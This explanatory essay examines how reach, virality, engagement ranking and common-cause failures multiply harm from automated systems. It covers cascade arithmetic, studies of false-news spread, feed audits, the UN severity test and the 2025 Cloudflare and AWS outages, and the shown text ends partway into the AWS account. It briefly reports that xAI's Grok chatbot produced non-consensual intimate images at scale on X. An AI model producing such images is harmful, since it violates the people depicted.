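# How networks and virality amplify harm from automated systems, and why the damage is hard to reverse

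## What reach, virality and network effects mean, and how harm is measured

An automated system is software that produces decisions or content without a person deciding each case. Banks, welfare agencies, employers and social media platforms all use such systems, and all of them make mistakes. How much harm a mistake does depends on the mistake itself, how many people the system serves, who copies its outputs, and which other programs act on them. Researchers in network science, economics, law and media all study this subject, but they sometimes use the same terms to mean different things.

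A classifier is a program that sorts items into categories, such as posts into "allowed" and "banned". If a classifier makes one error per thousand decisions on average, a small forum that uses it for 1,000 decisions should expect one error, and has about a 37 per cent chance of seeing none if errors fall at random. A platform that uses the same program for a billion decisions should expect a million errors. The forum's moderator can find one wrongly banned post and restore it the same morning. At ten minutes per case, the platform would need about 167,000 hours of staff time to correct its errors, or roughly a hundred people working for a year, in addition to the time it takes to find them among the billion decisions.

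Errors rarely fall at random, so an average error rate hides how much more often some users run into them than others. *Automated Trouble* (Saurwein and Spencer-Smith, 2021) defines an algorithmic error as a decision that conflicts with the rules, policy or intention of the system's owner. One of its examples is a moderation program that deletes a photo of a nude statue on a platform that allows such photos. A program with that fault is likely to delete many similar photos, so an art teacher runs into errors constantly while most other users never see one.

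### Reach, virality and the two network effects

*Reach* is the number of people or systems that receive an automated output or are affected by it. A person who sees the same false post four times counts once. The definition includes systems because much output goes to other software before any human sees it. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) draws a similar distinction between two European Union laws. The Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, deals with "horizontal" spread among users, while the AI Act deals with how a model's risks pass "vertically" into the products that companies build on it.

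Regulators already use reach as a stand-in for potential harm. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) describes them as the platforms with the widest reach and therefore the most potential for impact. The AI Act instead relies heavily on the amount of computation used in training. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Hacker and colleagues object that a small model embedded deep in critical infrastructure could fall below this threshold, while a huge model that society barely uses would exceed it. That seems right, although a count of users also falls short because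 it doesn't measure how badly each user fares.

*Amplification* is extra distribution due to a ranking system, measured against a stated baseline such as a feed in time order. *Virality* is spread in which those who receive an item pass it on. A post with ten million views need not be viral, because a platform may simply have put it at the top of ten million feeds. A *cascade* is the chain of shares, errors or failures that one initial event sets off. Its growth depends on the *reproduction number*, n\*, the average number of further items or failures that one causes directly. If n\* stays below 1, the cascade dies out, and its expected size, counting the first item, is

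1 + n\* + n\*² + n\*³ + … = 1 / (1 − n\*)

At n\* = 0.5 this comes to 2 items, at 0.9 to 10, and at 0.99 to 100, so small changes in n\* close to 1 greatly change the total. Above 1 the sum has no limit, and a cascade can keep growing until no one is left to reach or somebody stops it.

In economics, *network effect* means that a service gains value as more people use it, as a telephone does when more of one's friends own one. In network science, it means behaviour of a whole system that comes from how its parts connect. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the network-science meaning and gives power blackouts as an example. The lines most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded, so an engineer who inspects each line separately can miss them. Similarly, a software system may work as intended locally and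 still contribute to serious harm across the network.

The economic network effect draws users towards a single service, which increases that service's reach before anything has gone wrong. The network-science effect determines how a fault spreads once it has occurred.

### Harm from one decider and harm that spreads

Harm can be large because one system decides everyone's case, or because the harm spreads. *Dynamics of Social Harms in an Algorithmic Context* (Malik, Viljanen and colleagues, 2022) examines a case of each. MiDAS, Michigan's automated system for unemployment claims, wrongly accused many claimants of fraud, but it made each accusation directly, and the accusations did not spread from one claimant to another. In the flash crash of May 2010, trading programs reacted to one another's price moves and spread a fall in one market to others.

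Not every mass failure is viral, and the difference matters in practice. Once an agency switches off a single faulty decider, the system makes no new wrong decisions, though the old ones may go on hurting people. Deleting the original of a viral post leaves the copies in circulation. With one decider, errors grow in proportion to the number of decisions, whereas in a cascade they depend on n\*, which depends as much on the connections as on the item.

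A *common-cause failure* is one in which many systems fail together because they depend on the same faulty thing. *Monoculture*, where many organisations rely on the same model, data or supplier, makes such failures more likely. From outside, they can look like contagion, where failure spreads from one system to another, and the two are easiest to confuse when many organisations fail at once. If forty hospitals install the same bad update and all report trouble within an hour, the problem may seem to be spreading between them, but cutting the links between them will not help. Hammond and colleagues therefore treat the propagation of errors and the correlated failure of similar systems as separate problems.

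Some harms involve both a model and a platform. Hacker and colleagues point to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which produced intimate images of people without their consent, at scale, on the social network X. A single model made the images, and X supplied an audience. Hacker and colleagues expect the combined risk of a model and a platform to exceed the sum of their separate risks. This is plausible, but they argue for it without measuring it.

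### Adding up the harm

A simple account of total harm looks like this:

H = N × r × h − U

Here N is the number of faulty outputs, r the average number of people each one reaches, h the average harm per person reached, and U the part of the harm that somebody later undoes. "Faulty" must include outputs that are faulty from the standpoint of the people affected, even if they match the owner's intentions. Saurwein and Spencer-Smith list several kinds of harm that can occur without a malfunction, such as discrimination by advertisers who use targeting tools.

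Suppose the platform's million errors each lock one person out of an account, at a cost of €20 in lost time and income. Then N is 1,000,000, r is 1, and the harm is €20 million. If appeals reverse a quarter of that harm, €15 million remains. Now suppose an automated service issues a single false alert that reaches a million people and costs each of them €20. The gross harm is again €20 million, but repairing it requires one correction that reaches the same million people, rather than a million separate findings of error.

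Removal is not part of U, because taking down a false post keeps r from growing but restores nothing to people who have already acted on it. How much harm removal can prevent depends on the *takedown delay*, the time from an item's publication to its removal, including the time before anyone notices it. This delay can be compared with the item's *half-life*, the time by which a post has drawn half of its eventual direct reactions. U is also limited by *irreversibility*, the degree to which those harmed cannot return to their earlier position, at any cost or in time for it to help.

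Multiplying reach by harm per person can give the wrong total for several reasons, and the easiest to fix is the use of averages. Suppose one post reaches 10 people and does 100 units of harm to each, while another reaches 1,000 people and does 1 unit to each. The true total is 2,000. Multiplying two posts by their average reach (505) and their average harm per person (50.5) gives 51,005, about 25 times the true total. Averaging harm over the people reached, rather than over the posts, corrects the error.

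Overlapping exposure is harder to account for. Ten false posts that reach 100,000 people each may have reached a million different people or the same 100,000 ten times, and N × r is the same in both cases. The effect of repeated exposure is also unclear. The tenth copy of a false rumour may add little to what its reader already believes, while the tenth abusive message may hurt more than the first nine did.

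Harms also interact when they fall on the same person. Losing €200 in benefits is a nuisance to someone with a salary, but it can mean missing the rent for someone whose bank has just frozen their account because of another automated decision. If one agency records only the lost benefits and another records only the frozen account, both will understate the harm.

Finally, some harm is collective, meaning that it goes beyond the sum of individual impacts. Hacker and colleagues include collective harm among their four criteria for systemic risk, along with scale and scope, potential irreversibility, and complexity. If false reports convince enough voters that officials rigged a count, they damage the election itself, and adding up the effects on each voter would not measure that damage.

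H measures gross harm, without comparing it to the harm an alternative would cause. Human clerks who err five times in a thousand would make five million errors over a billion decisions, so a million errors by an automated system over the same number of decisions is not by itself an argument against automation. An assessment of the system has to compare its harm with that of the realistic alternative, including any differences in how the errors cluster and how easily people can get them corrected.

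### The United Nations severity test

Human rights practice has a way to measure harm without the multiplication. It comes from the United Nations *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which John Ruggie, a special representative of the Secretary-General, prepared and the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. The principles are not legally binding. Under the official commentary to Principle 14, "Severity of impacts will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character."

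The United Nations' interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines scale as the gravity of the impact, though the technology industry usually uses the word for numbers. The guide defines scope as the number of people affected, now or later, and irremediability as any limits on the ability to restore them to a situation at least the same as, or equivalent to, the one they were in before. Money matters only to the extent that it can restore them. In the terms used above, scale is roughly h, scope is roughly the number of people reached, and irremediability is what U cannot cover.

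Any one of the three is enough to make an impact severe, so the severity test can rank harms differently from the product. If a faulty billing program takes €1 from each of ten million customers, the product is €10 million. If a faulty eviction program wrongly costs one family a home worth €200,000, the product is fifty times smaller, but the family can still come first under the severity test. Under the United Nations' interpretation, a benefit in one area also cannot offset a failure to respect human rights in another, so 999 million correct decisions do not make up for the wrong ones.

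Under Principle 24, a company that cannot address all its impacts at once should begin with those that are most severe or that delay would make irremediable. The guide gives the example of unfairly dismissed workers, who may have to move away for other jobs if a remedy takes too long, making it harder to reinstate them. It also notes, without giving data, that impacts of greater scale or scope often have less chance of being remedied. Unlike ordinary risk assessment, which weighs severity against probability, the guide holds that low probability alone cannot justify giving a severe impact lower priority.

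The test is a limited measure of harm because it has no numerical threshold and severity is relative to a company's other impacts. Two firms could apply it honestly and rank the same fault differently. It is also written for businesses, whereas a state agency that runs a benefits system is bound by the state's own human rights obligations.

### Whether algorithms change which harms arise

People lost benefits through clerical error and markets crashed long before software was involved. Malik and colleagues, at the University of Turku in Finland, argue that algorithmic technologies may not alter which harms arise, but do change how and to what extent they emerge, and on whom they fall. Their work draws on zemiology, the study of social harm, including damage that criminal law often does not recognise as crime.

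They describe three effects. Algorithms systematise harm, because a few design choices apply to an entire population, where many officials would once have erred in different ways. They also speed up its spread, since connected systems act faster than people can intervene, and blur its causes, which makes it hard to establish who did what to whom. All three effects fit the account above fairly well. Systematising raises N and makes the errors alike, speed raises the number of people reached before anyone reacts, and blurring lowers U, because victims must be identified before anyone can undo the harm to them.

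The paper's evidence is weaker than its argument. The paper is conceptual and draws on earlier studies, journalism and official documents about three cases, one for each effect. The cases were chosen partly because other scholars had already examined them at length, which favours famous failures. The paper doesn't compare them with automated systems that worked or manual systems that failed just as badly. By the paper's own account, the flash crash, its example of speed, caused limited losses, so it is better evidence of the harm speed could cause than of harm it has caused.

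Blurring is the weakest of the three. Its example is Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that acquired Facebook users' data without their explicit consent and claimed to hold 5,000 data points on each of 230 million Americans. Malik and colleagues concede that the effect on votes is unknown. They cite one assessment that put the firm's predictions at around 60 per cent accurate and concluded that it changed few votes, if any. They treat the uncertainty as a sign that algorithms hide harm, but the effect would be just as uncertain if the targeting had done nothing.

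The main thesis is also hard to refute, because almost any harm looks old under a broad enough description. Fake intimate images made by a chatbot, for example, could count as a new harm or as a new means of sexual harassment. Malik and colleagues themselves allow that technology possibly affects the kinds of harm as well, so their thesis is probably best read as a claim about emphasis.

Saurwein and Spencer-Smith reached a compatible view from a broader collection of cases. They gathered media reports and academic papers from 2018 and 2019 about harms on Facebook, YouTube, Instagram and Twitter, and sorted them by the part that algorithms played: making errors, being used by manipulators, reinforcing existing harms, enabling harmful practices, and strengthening the platforms' own power. They concluded that harms come from algorithms combined with platform design, commercial interests, social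 practices and context. Because the collection began with internet searches, it shows which harms journalists and academics had noticed, not how common each kind is. Still, only one of the five groups consists of errors, which suggests that a lower error rate would leave much of the harm in place.

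## How sharing and ranking spread a harmful item

A harmful post reaches most of its audience because people share it or because ranking software shows it to them. On most large platforms, sharing and ranking work together. The spread from sharing is easier to calculate, and doing that first makes the effect of ranking easier to follow.

### The size of a cascade

The reproduction number n\* counts only direct reshares, so a reshare of a reshare counts towards the reshare, not the original. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) uses the same quantity for Hawkes processes, which are statistical models in which each event makes further events more likely.

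There is a quick way to reach the formula for a cascade's expected size without adding up the generations. Call that size S. Each direct reshare starts a smaller cascade of its own, and if n\* stays the same throughout, that smaller cascade also has an expected size of S. The total is then the original post plus n\* cascades of size S:

S = 1 + n\* × S, so S = 1 / (1 − n\*)

*Feature Driven and Point Process Approaches for Popularity Prediction* (2016) adds up the generations instead and leaves out the original post, so its totals are lower by one.

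S is one divided by the gap between n\* and 1. A 10 per cent rise in resharing therefore does little for an item that hardly spreads, and a great deal for one that almost keeps itself going:

| n\* before | Expected posts | n\* after a 10% rise | Expected posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.22 | 1.28 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.55 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.88 | 8.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.99 | 100 |

Multiplying the number of new people who see each post by the fraction of them who reshare it gives n\*. If 90 people see a post and 1 per cent of them reshare it, n\* is 0.9. Either nine more viewers per post or a resharing rate of 1.1 per cent would raise it to 0.99.

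Platforms affect how often people reshare an item by making it easier or harder to do. *Do Diffusion Protocols Govern Cascade Growth?* (2018) examined 98 of the largest cascades on Facebook. In some, people only had to tap a button to reshare an image. In the ALS Ice Bucket Challenge, they had to film themselves, post the video and nominate others. Cascades that took more effort to join spread more slowly, but people were more likely to join when staying out risked others' disapproval. A harmful item therefore spreads faster if it can be reshared with one tap, and people are more likely to take up a harmful dare if someone nominates them.

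Cascades close to the threshold also last for many generations. At n\* = 0.9, the original post and the first six generations supply just over half of the expected total. At 0.99, reaching half takes 68 generations. Removing the post can prevent later spread, but *If It Looks Like a User* (Verdolotti, 2026) cites an audit of major platforms in which even moderate takedown delays made moderation drastically less effective.

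When n\* is above 1, the formula no longer applies. At n\* = 1.5, the twentieth generation alone would contain about 3,300 posts on average, and the fortieth about 11 million. No real item can sustain this growth for long, because more and more of the people it reaches have already seen it. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), which models the popularity of online videos, likewise notes that attention is finite and runs out. As new readers become scarce, n\* falls below 1 and the cascade dies down, though by then it may have reached most of the people it could reach.

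### Why most items die and a few dominate

Most cascades are much smaller than the expected total of ten posts. If n\* is 0.9 and reshares fall at random, about 41 per cent of posts get no reshares, and about 56 per cent of cascades end with one or two posts. A few large cascades pull the average up to ten. Items above the threshold can also die out by chance. At n\* = 1.5, about 42 per cent of cascades still end early because the first few people who see the item happen not to pass it on.

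Differences in n\* between items make the totals even more unequal. If 99 rumours have an n\* of 0.2 and one has an n\* of 0.99, the 99 will produce about 124 posts in total, while the one will produce 100, or about 45 per cent of all the posts.

Real data look even more lopsided. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) traced about a billion cascades on Twitter (now X) between July 2011 and June 2012, each starting with a link to a news story, video, image or petition. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts. Only about one in 4,000 reached 100 posts, and about one in 100,000 reached 1,000.

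With an average of 1.3, the formula gives an n\* of about 0.23. *SIR-Hawkes* (2017) estimated n\* separately for each cascade and found a peak around 0.2 in two of its three datasets, followed by a long tail of higher values. The third dataset, of YouTube videos, had a second peak around 1.5. So the average item on these platforms is far below the threshold and would die out anyway, but some items aren't, and a safety team worried about harm should plan mainly for those.

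### Broadcast and person-to-person spread

Goel and colleagues counted posts rather than readers, so a false claim that a celebrity sends to ten million followers counts as a cascade of one if nobody reposts it. This is an extreme case of *broadcast*, in which many people receive an item directly from the same source. In viral spread, an item passes from person to person over many generations. A graph of total shares over time is not a reliable way to distinguish the two, because the most and least viral cascades that Goel and colleagues displayed had growth curves of almost the same shape.

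To measure the difference, they drew each cascade as a tree, with a line from each post to the one that it came from. The cascade's *structural virality* is the average distance between all pairs of posts in the tree:

ν = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × Σ dᵢⱼ

Here n is the number of posts, dᵢⱼ is the number of steps between posts i and j, and the sum runs over all ordered pairs. If 99 people repost directly from one source, most pairs of posts are two steps apart (up to the source and down again), so ν is 1.98. If 100 people pass an item along in a single line, ν is about 33.7.

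The largest cascades looked more like broadcasts from a single source than long chains of person-to-person sharing. Among images and videos with at least 10,000 reposts, the median structural virality was below 3. Petitions were more viral, with a median between 7 and 8, possibly because they lacked large accounts to broadcast them. The correlation between a cascade's size and its structural virality was 0.2 for news, 0.04 for petitions, and essentially zero for pictures and videos. Goel and colleagues concluded that if popularity depends consistently on any one feature, it is the size of the largest broadcast within the cascade. *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports that broadcast also dominates the largest cascades on Weibo, a Chinese platform.

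Accounts with huge followings, or hubs, explain much of this. *Social Contagion* (2012), a study of Twitter and the news-sharing site Digg, describes how a hub that joins a cascade makes it much wider without making it much deeper. Hubs also move the tipping point. Suppose a user with an average number of connections would pass an item on to r others. Goel and colleagues give the value of r at which large cascades become possible as

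r = 1 / (1 + (σ/k)²)

where k is the average number of connections and σ is their standard deviation, a measure of how much they vary. If everyone has about the same number, the tipping point is close to 1. If σ is three times k, it drops to 0.1. Well-connected people are more likely to receive an item and have more people to pass it on to, so the people in a cascade tend to be better connected than the average user. An estimate of n\* from the posts in the cascade already includes this advantage, while an estimate based on the average user misses it.

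An item can become a hit without being unusually appealing. Goel and colleagues simulated the spread of equally infectious items on a network of 25 million people that included hubs. The simulation reproduced many features of the Twitter data, though not the full variety of cascade shapes. *T-RECS* (2021), which presents a tool for simulating recommendation systems, repeated the simulation and also found only a weak relationship between the size of popular cascades and their structural virality.

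All of these measurements depend on knowing who got an item from whom, and platforms rarely publish that. *Information diffusion assumptions can distort our understanding of social network dynamics* (2024) notes that X, Bluesky and similar services credit every reshare to the original poster, so researchers have to reconstruct the path, with more room for error in larger cascades. Goel and colleagues usually assigned each post to the followed account that had most recently posted the same item. They estimate that this identified the right source in about 95 per cent of cases, but even at that rate, a chain of ten links could easily contain a mistake.

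### Whether false news spreads further than true news

The harm depends partly on whether false items have a higher n\* than true ones. The best-known study of this, *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018), covers about 126,000 rumour cascades that spread on Twitter between 2006 and 2017. About 3 million people posted the rumours more than 4.5 million times. Six fact-checking organisations supplied the verdicts on the rumours, and they agreed with one another in 95 to 98 per cent of cases.

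True rumours rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1 per cent of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True rumours also took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Those who spread falsehoods had fewer followers on average, so larger initial audiences could not explain the gap. After accounting for followers, activity and several other account features, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that users were 70 per cent more likely to retweet false rumours than true ones. A moderate difference in what people choose to share can produce a large difference in reach. If true rumours had an n\* of 0.5, a 70 per cent increase would bring false ones to 0.85, and the expected cascade would grow from 2 posts to 6.7.

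People may have shared false rumours more than true ones because they like to pass on something new. The false rumours differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days, and replies to them expressed more surprise and disgust. But Vosoughi and colleagues don't claim to have shown that novelty causes the retweets.

The researchers also considered whether bots caused the gap between true and false news. Bots sped up both about equally, and the gap remained after they removed bots from the data. *Influence of fake news in Twitter during the 2016 US presidential election* gives bots a larger role, because automated accounts that spread fake news were much more active than those that spread other news. The two findings are compatible, because bots can add many false posts without being the reason people find falsehoods more worth sharing.

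A more serious worry is that fact-checkers don't pick claims at random. They may prefer false claims that are already popular, which would make false claims seem to spread more than they do. To test this, Vosoughi and colleagues had three students check a second sample of 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had examined, and the results were nearly identical. This is a good answer to that worry, but the second sample still consisted of rumours, and a true rumour differs from an ordinary news report. They also mention an earlier study of about 4,000 rumours on Facebook, in which true rumours got more shares each than false ones. They don't consider it definitive because it was smaller and its data ended before the rise of false news after 2013.

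Vosoughi and colleagues also concluded that falsehood spreads more virally, through longer chains and more branching. Juul and Ugander (2021) showed, in *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, that this difference comes from the size of the cascades. Bigger cascades are usually deeper and broader whatever their content, and the false ones were bigger. When Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size, the structural differences disappeared. Stanford University (2021) explains that if a true story and a false story had each reached 100 people, the pattern of sharing would not reveal which was which.

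This doesn't refute the finding that false rumours reached more people. Stanford Engineering's *How do you beat fake news* overstates the result by presenting it as going against the belief that fake news spreads faster and wider than truth, even though it accepts that false cascades are bigger. Juul and Ugander attribute the difference mainly to the "basic infectiousness" of the two kinds of news, which is roughly what n\* measures. Structural differences between videos, images, news and petitions did persist at equal size, so the method can detect real differences.

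The correction means that if a platform put warnings on stories with long sharing chains, without reading them, it would flag true stories as often as false ones among stories shared equally often. Measures that make all resharing a little harder should still help, because they lower n\*, but they slow down true stories too.

*Emotions explain differences in the diffusion of true vs. false social media rumors* again found that false rumours on Twitter produced larger cascades than true ones. The false cascades lasted about 150 hours on average, compared with 72 for the true ones. The finding about size seems reasonably secure for fact-checked rumours on Twitter. The reconstruction problem also affects it less, since counting how many people reshared a post does not require knowing whom each of them got it from. It is much less clear whether the finding holds on other platforms.

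### Inside an engagement-ranked feed

Users choose what to reshare from the items they see. On most large platforms, software selects those items by predicting how each user will react.

It begins by collecting candidates, which typically include recent posts from accounts the user follows and often posts from accounts she doesn't. A trained model then estimates how likely she is to react to each candidate in various ways. Twitter's system used ten types of reaction in April 2023, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. They included retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video, and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The software next combines the predictions into a score, in the simplest case by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding the results:

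score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

A hypothetical feed scores each post by adding up the chances of a like, a reshare and a reply, weighted by 1, 5 and 10 respectively. A sober news report has a 5 per cent chance of a like, 0.5 per cent of a reshare and 0.2 per cent of a reply, so it scores 0.095. An enraging rumour has a 2 per cent chance of each, so it scores 0.32. The rumour ranks higher even though readers are less than half as likely to like it. Replies pointing out that the rumour is false also push it up, unless the designers have found a way to discount them.

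The software then displays the highest-scoring posts first. Milli and colleagues cite an audit in which Twitter users viewed about 30 tweets per session on average, so few users would reach a post ranked 200th. Finally, the user's reactions become data for the next round of predictions. A post that happens to do well with its first viewers can move up the ranking and gain more viewers and reactions, which prolongs the effect of its early luck.

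Ranking can raise both parts of n\* by showing each reshare to more of the resharer's followers and by picking the followers most likely to pass it on. For the rumour with 90 viewers per post, nine more viewers per post multiplied the expected cascade by ten. But a feed has a limited number of places, so moving one post up moves others down. A platform can also use ranking to lower the n\* of a post it considers harmful.

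Recommendations can also reach people whom no chain of shares would have reached. The Hawkes tutorial distinguishes offspring, which earlier events cause, from "immigrants", which arrive from outside. If recommendations lead m outsiders to post the rumour, each starts a new cascade, and the expected total becomes (1 + m) / (1 − n\*). When n\* is 0.9, 50 such outsiders raise the expected total from 10 posts to 510. Most viewers never repost anything, so a recommendation can also show a post to a million more people without enlarging the cascade, and a count of reshares alone will miss them.

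Over time, ranking affects what people make. X pays some premium accounts according to the engagement they attract, and during the war between the United States and Iran in 2026 the platform filled with fake videos. The Straits Times' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* describes a premium account's AI-generated video of the Burj Khalifa in flames, which drew more than two million views. The account ignored a request from X's head of product to label it. X had announced on 3 March that it would suspend creators from its payment scheme for 90 days if they posted AI-generated war videos without disclosing it, but many accounts that post such videos aren't in the scheme. It's unclear how many of the Burj Khalifa video's views came from ranking, since followers and reshares could have supplied them too.

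### What audits and experiments have found

Separating the effect of ranking from that of users' own choices requires comparing different feeds for the same user. Milli and colleagues did this in February 2023 with 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. For each tweet, shown in random order, participants said which emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see more like it.

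The ranked feeds contained more anger, more partisanship and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents. Milli and colleagues report differences in standard deviations (SD), which compare the size of a gap with the ordinary variation between tweets:

| Outcome, relative to the feed in time order | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that authors expressed, all tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger that authors expressed, political tweets | +0.75 SD |
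| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards the opposing political group | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the opposing group | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 SD |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.24 would mean that the average ranked tweet was more partisan than about 59 per cent of the tweets in time order. For anger in political tweets, the figure would be about 77 per cent. The differences are noticeable but not overwhelming, except perhaps the one for anger. Internal tests at Twitter had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, but the two bottom rows show that they didn't want the political tweets it chose for them.

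The audit covered only one moment for each participant, and the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall. Most importantly, the audit measured anger and hostility, not falsehood or harm, so an angry tweet about a real injustice counted the same as an angry lie.

An experiment that changes what people see and measures the effect gives stronger evidence about cause than an audit can. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment on X with 1,256 consenting participants. The researchers used a large language model to identify posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, and reordered feeds in real time so that participants saw more or fewer of them. Exposure to these posts immediately increased negative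 emotions such as anger and sadness, and the researchers conclude that it can also alter affective polarisation, meaning dislike of people on the other political side. The experiment shows what a ranking that favours such posts can do, but it does not measure how strongly X's own ranking favours them.

Two large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, which Guess and co-workers published in 2023, suggest less reason to worry. One tested the platforms' feed algorithms and, Milli and colleagues report, found no significant effect on affective polarisation measured between two weeks and three months after the start. The other examined reshared posts and found, according to its title, that reshares amplify political news but "do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions".

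These results conflict less than they seem to. Milli and colleagues asked readers how they felt immediately after each tweet, and those feelings may well fade within days. Piccardi and colleagues changed the amount of one especially hostile kind of content, while changing the whole feed alters many things at once, and some of the effects may cancel out. The 2020 experiments do cast doubt on inferring that content changed people's minds because they saw more of it.

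These experiments could not show what ranking does to a whole society, because they changed the feeds of some users while everyone else's stayed the same. Suppose a rumour has an n\* of 0.99 and an expected total of 100 posts. If a new feed cuts the number of people who see each post by 10 per cent, and everyone gets that feed, n\* falls to 0.891 and the total to about 9. If only 1 per cent of users get it, the total falls to about 91, and those users still live among people who have seen the rumour. Such an experiment would also miss changes in what creators produce, as Milli and colleagues note. Ranking may therefore have larger effects than these experiments found, but their limits are not evidence that it does.

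### Why the baseline changes the answer

Measuring amplification means comparing a ranked feed with another feed, and the choice of comparison can change the result. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranked feed with a feed in time order and, in an exploratory analysis, with a feed of the tweets that participants said they most wanted to see. The ranked feed made readers feel worse about their political opponents than the time-ordered feed did, but there was no significant difference in those feelings between the ranked feed and the preferred one. The preferred feed contained less hostility overall, mainly because it removed tweets that attacked the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. People could therefore cite the study to blame either the algorithm or its readers for this hostility.

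A feed in time order is a biased baseline for measuring how much ranking amplifies a post. It favours accounts that post often, and past ranking influences it too, because people tend to follow accounts that ranking once showed them, and writers learn which posts do well. If ranking has made posts across the platform angrier over the years, both the ranked and time-ordered feeds will contain angrier posts, and the difference between them will understate the effect. If the user doesn't follow an account, a time-ordered feed of followed accounts would show its posts only when somebody reshared them. The baseline for such a post may therefore be zero, in which case no ratio can express how much ranking amplified it.

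Researchers also have to decide whether to compare the proportion of harmful posts in each feed or the number a user sees. Suppose a user reads 20 posts a day in a chronological feed, of which 12 per cent are harmful, and 30 posts a day in a ranked feed, of which 10 per cent are. The ranked feed has a lower proportion of harmful posts, but it shows her 3 a day instead of 2.4 because it keeps her reading for longer. The number she sees is the relevant measure for estimating total harm.

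Some widely quoted figures have no baseline. Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *8% - 10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…*, combined 151 audits of YouTube, TikTok, Amazon and other services, and found that roughly 8 to 10 per cent of recommendations were "bad", meaning potentially harmful. They state that they don't estimate how much harm followed. The figure is useful for judging how often people are recommended such content, but it can't show whether the algorithms increased their exposure to it. If users would have found bad items 4 per cent of the time without recommendations, the algorithms roughly doubled the rate, but if they would have found them 15 per cent of the time, the algorithms reduced it.

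## How one faulty component causes failures everywhere at once

A faulty chatbot can give bad advice to millions of people even if nobody shares its answers and no feed promotes them, because all of those people use it. The size of a common-cause failure like this one depends on how many people or systems rely on the faulty part, not on the reproduction number.

### The arithmetic of failing together

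Suppose a hundred online services each have a 1 per cent chance of failing on any given day. If they fail independently, one fails per day on average, and ten or more fail on the same day less than once in ten million days. Now suppose all hundred depend on one login system that fails on 1 per cent of days, and nothing else ever goes wrong. The average is still one failure per day, but on one day in a hundred every service is down.

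The variance, which measures how far the number of failures tends to stray from its average, shows the difference. If X is the number of services that fail, n the number of services, p the chance that each one fails, and ρ the correlation between any two of them, then

Var(X) = n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

When ρ is 0, the services are independent and the variance is just the first term, n p (1 − p). The rest of the variance comes from pairs of services that tend to fail together, and it grows quickly with n because each service can pair with n − 1 others. For the hundred services, the variance is 0.99 if they are independent and 99 if they always fail together.

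Even if the login system causes only a tenth of each service's failures, ρ is about 0.1 and the variance is 10.8. All hundred services then fail together about once in a thousand days, still more than 10,000 times as often as ten independent services would all fail together.

When many services fail at once, each failure does more harm because people lose their alternatives. Someone whose bank card stops working can usually pay with another bank's card, unless that bank is down too. The expected total harm is therefore higher than if the same number of failures happened at separate times.

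### Two outages in the autumn of 2025

Cloudflare, a company that relays traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks, published a post-mortem of its outage on 18 November 2025 (Cloudflare, 2025). Part of its filter is a machine-learning model that scores how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its "features", the traits it uses to make predictions, and a database query rebuilds that file every five minutes.

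That morning, engineers changed the permissions on the database. The query didn't specify which part of the database to read, so it began to return duplicate features. The file normally listed about 60 features, and the software that routes traffic had memory set aside for only 200. When the duplicates took the file past 200, the software crashed and visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. Some customers were on an older version of the software, which kept running but gave all traffic a bot score of zero. Customers on that version who had set it to block bots would have turned away many real people.

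Cloudflare quickly sends each new file to every machine in its network because attackers change their tactics quickly. The engineers were introducing the permissions change to one part of the database cluster at a time, but this gave little protection because a single updated part could produce a bad file that then went to every machine.

The gradual change also made the fault harder to diagnose. The query ran every five minutes, sometimes on an updated part of the cluster and sometimes on an old one, so the network kept failing and recovering. The team suspected an attack, and became more suspicious when Cloudflare's status page, which another company hosts, happened to go down too.

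Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power and storage to other companies, had a longer outage the month before. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began in the system that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service, in the Northern Virginia region. One program, the Planner, regularly creates plans that specify which machines each address should lead to. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently so that the system can survive the loss of one copy.

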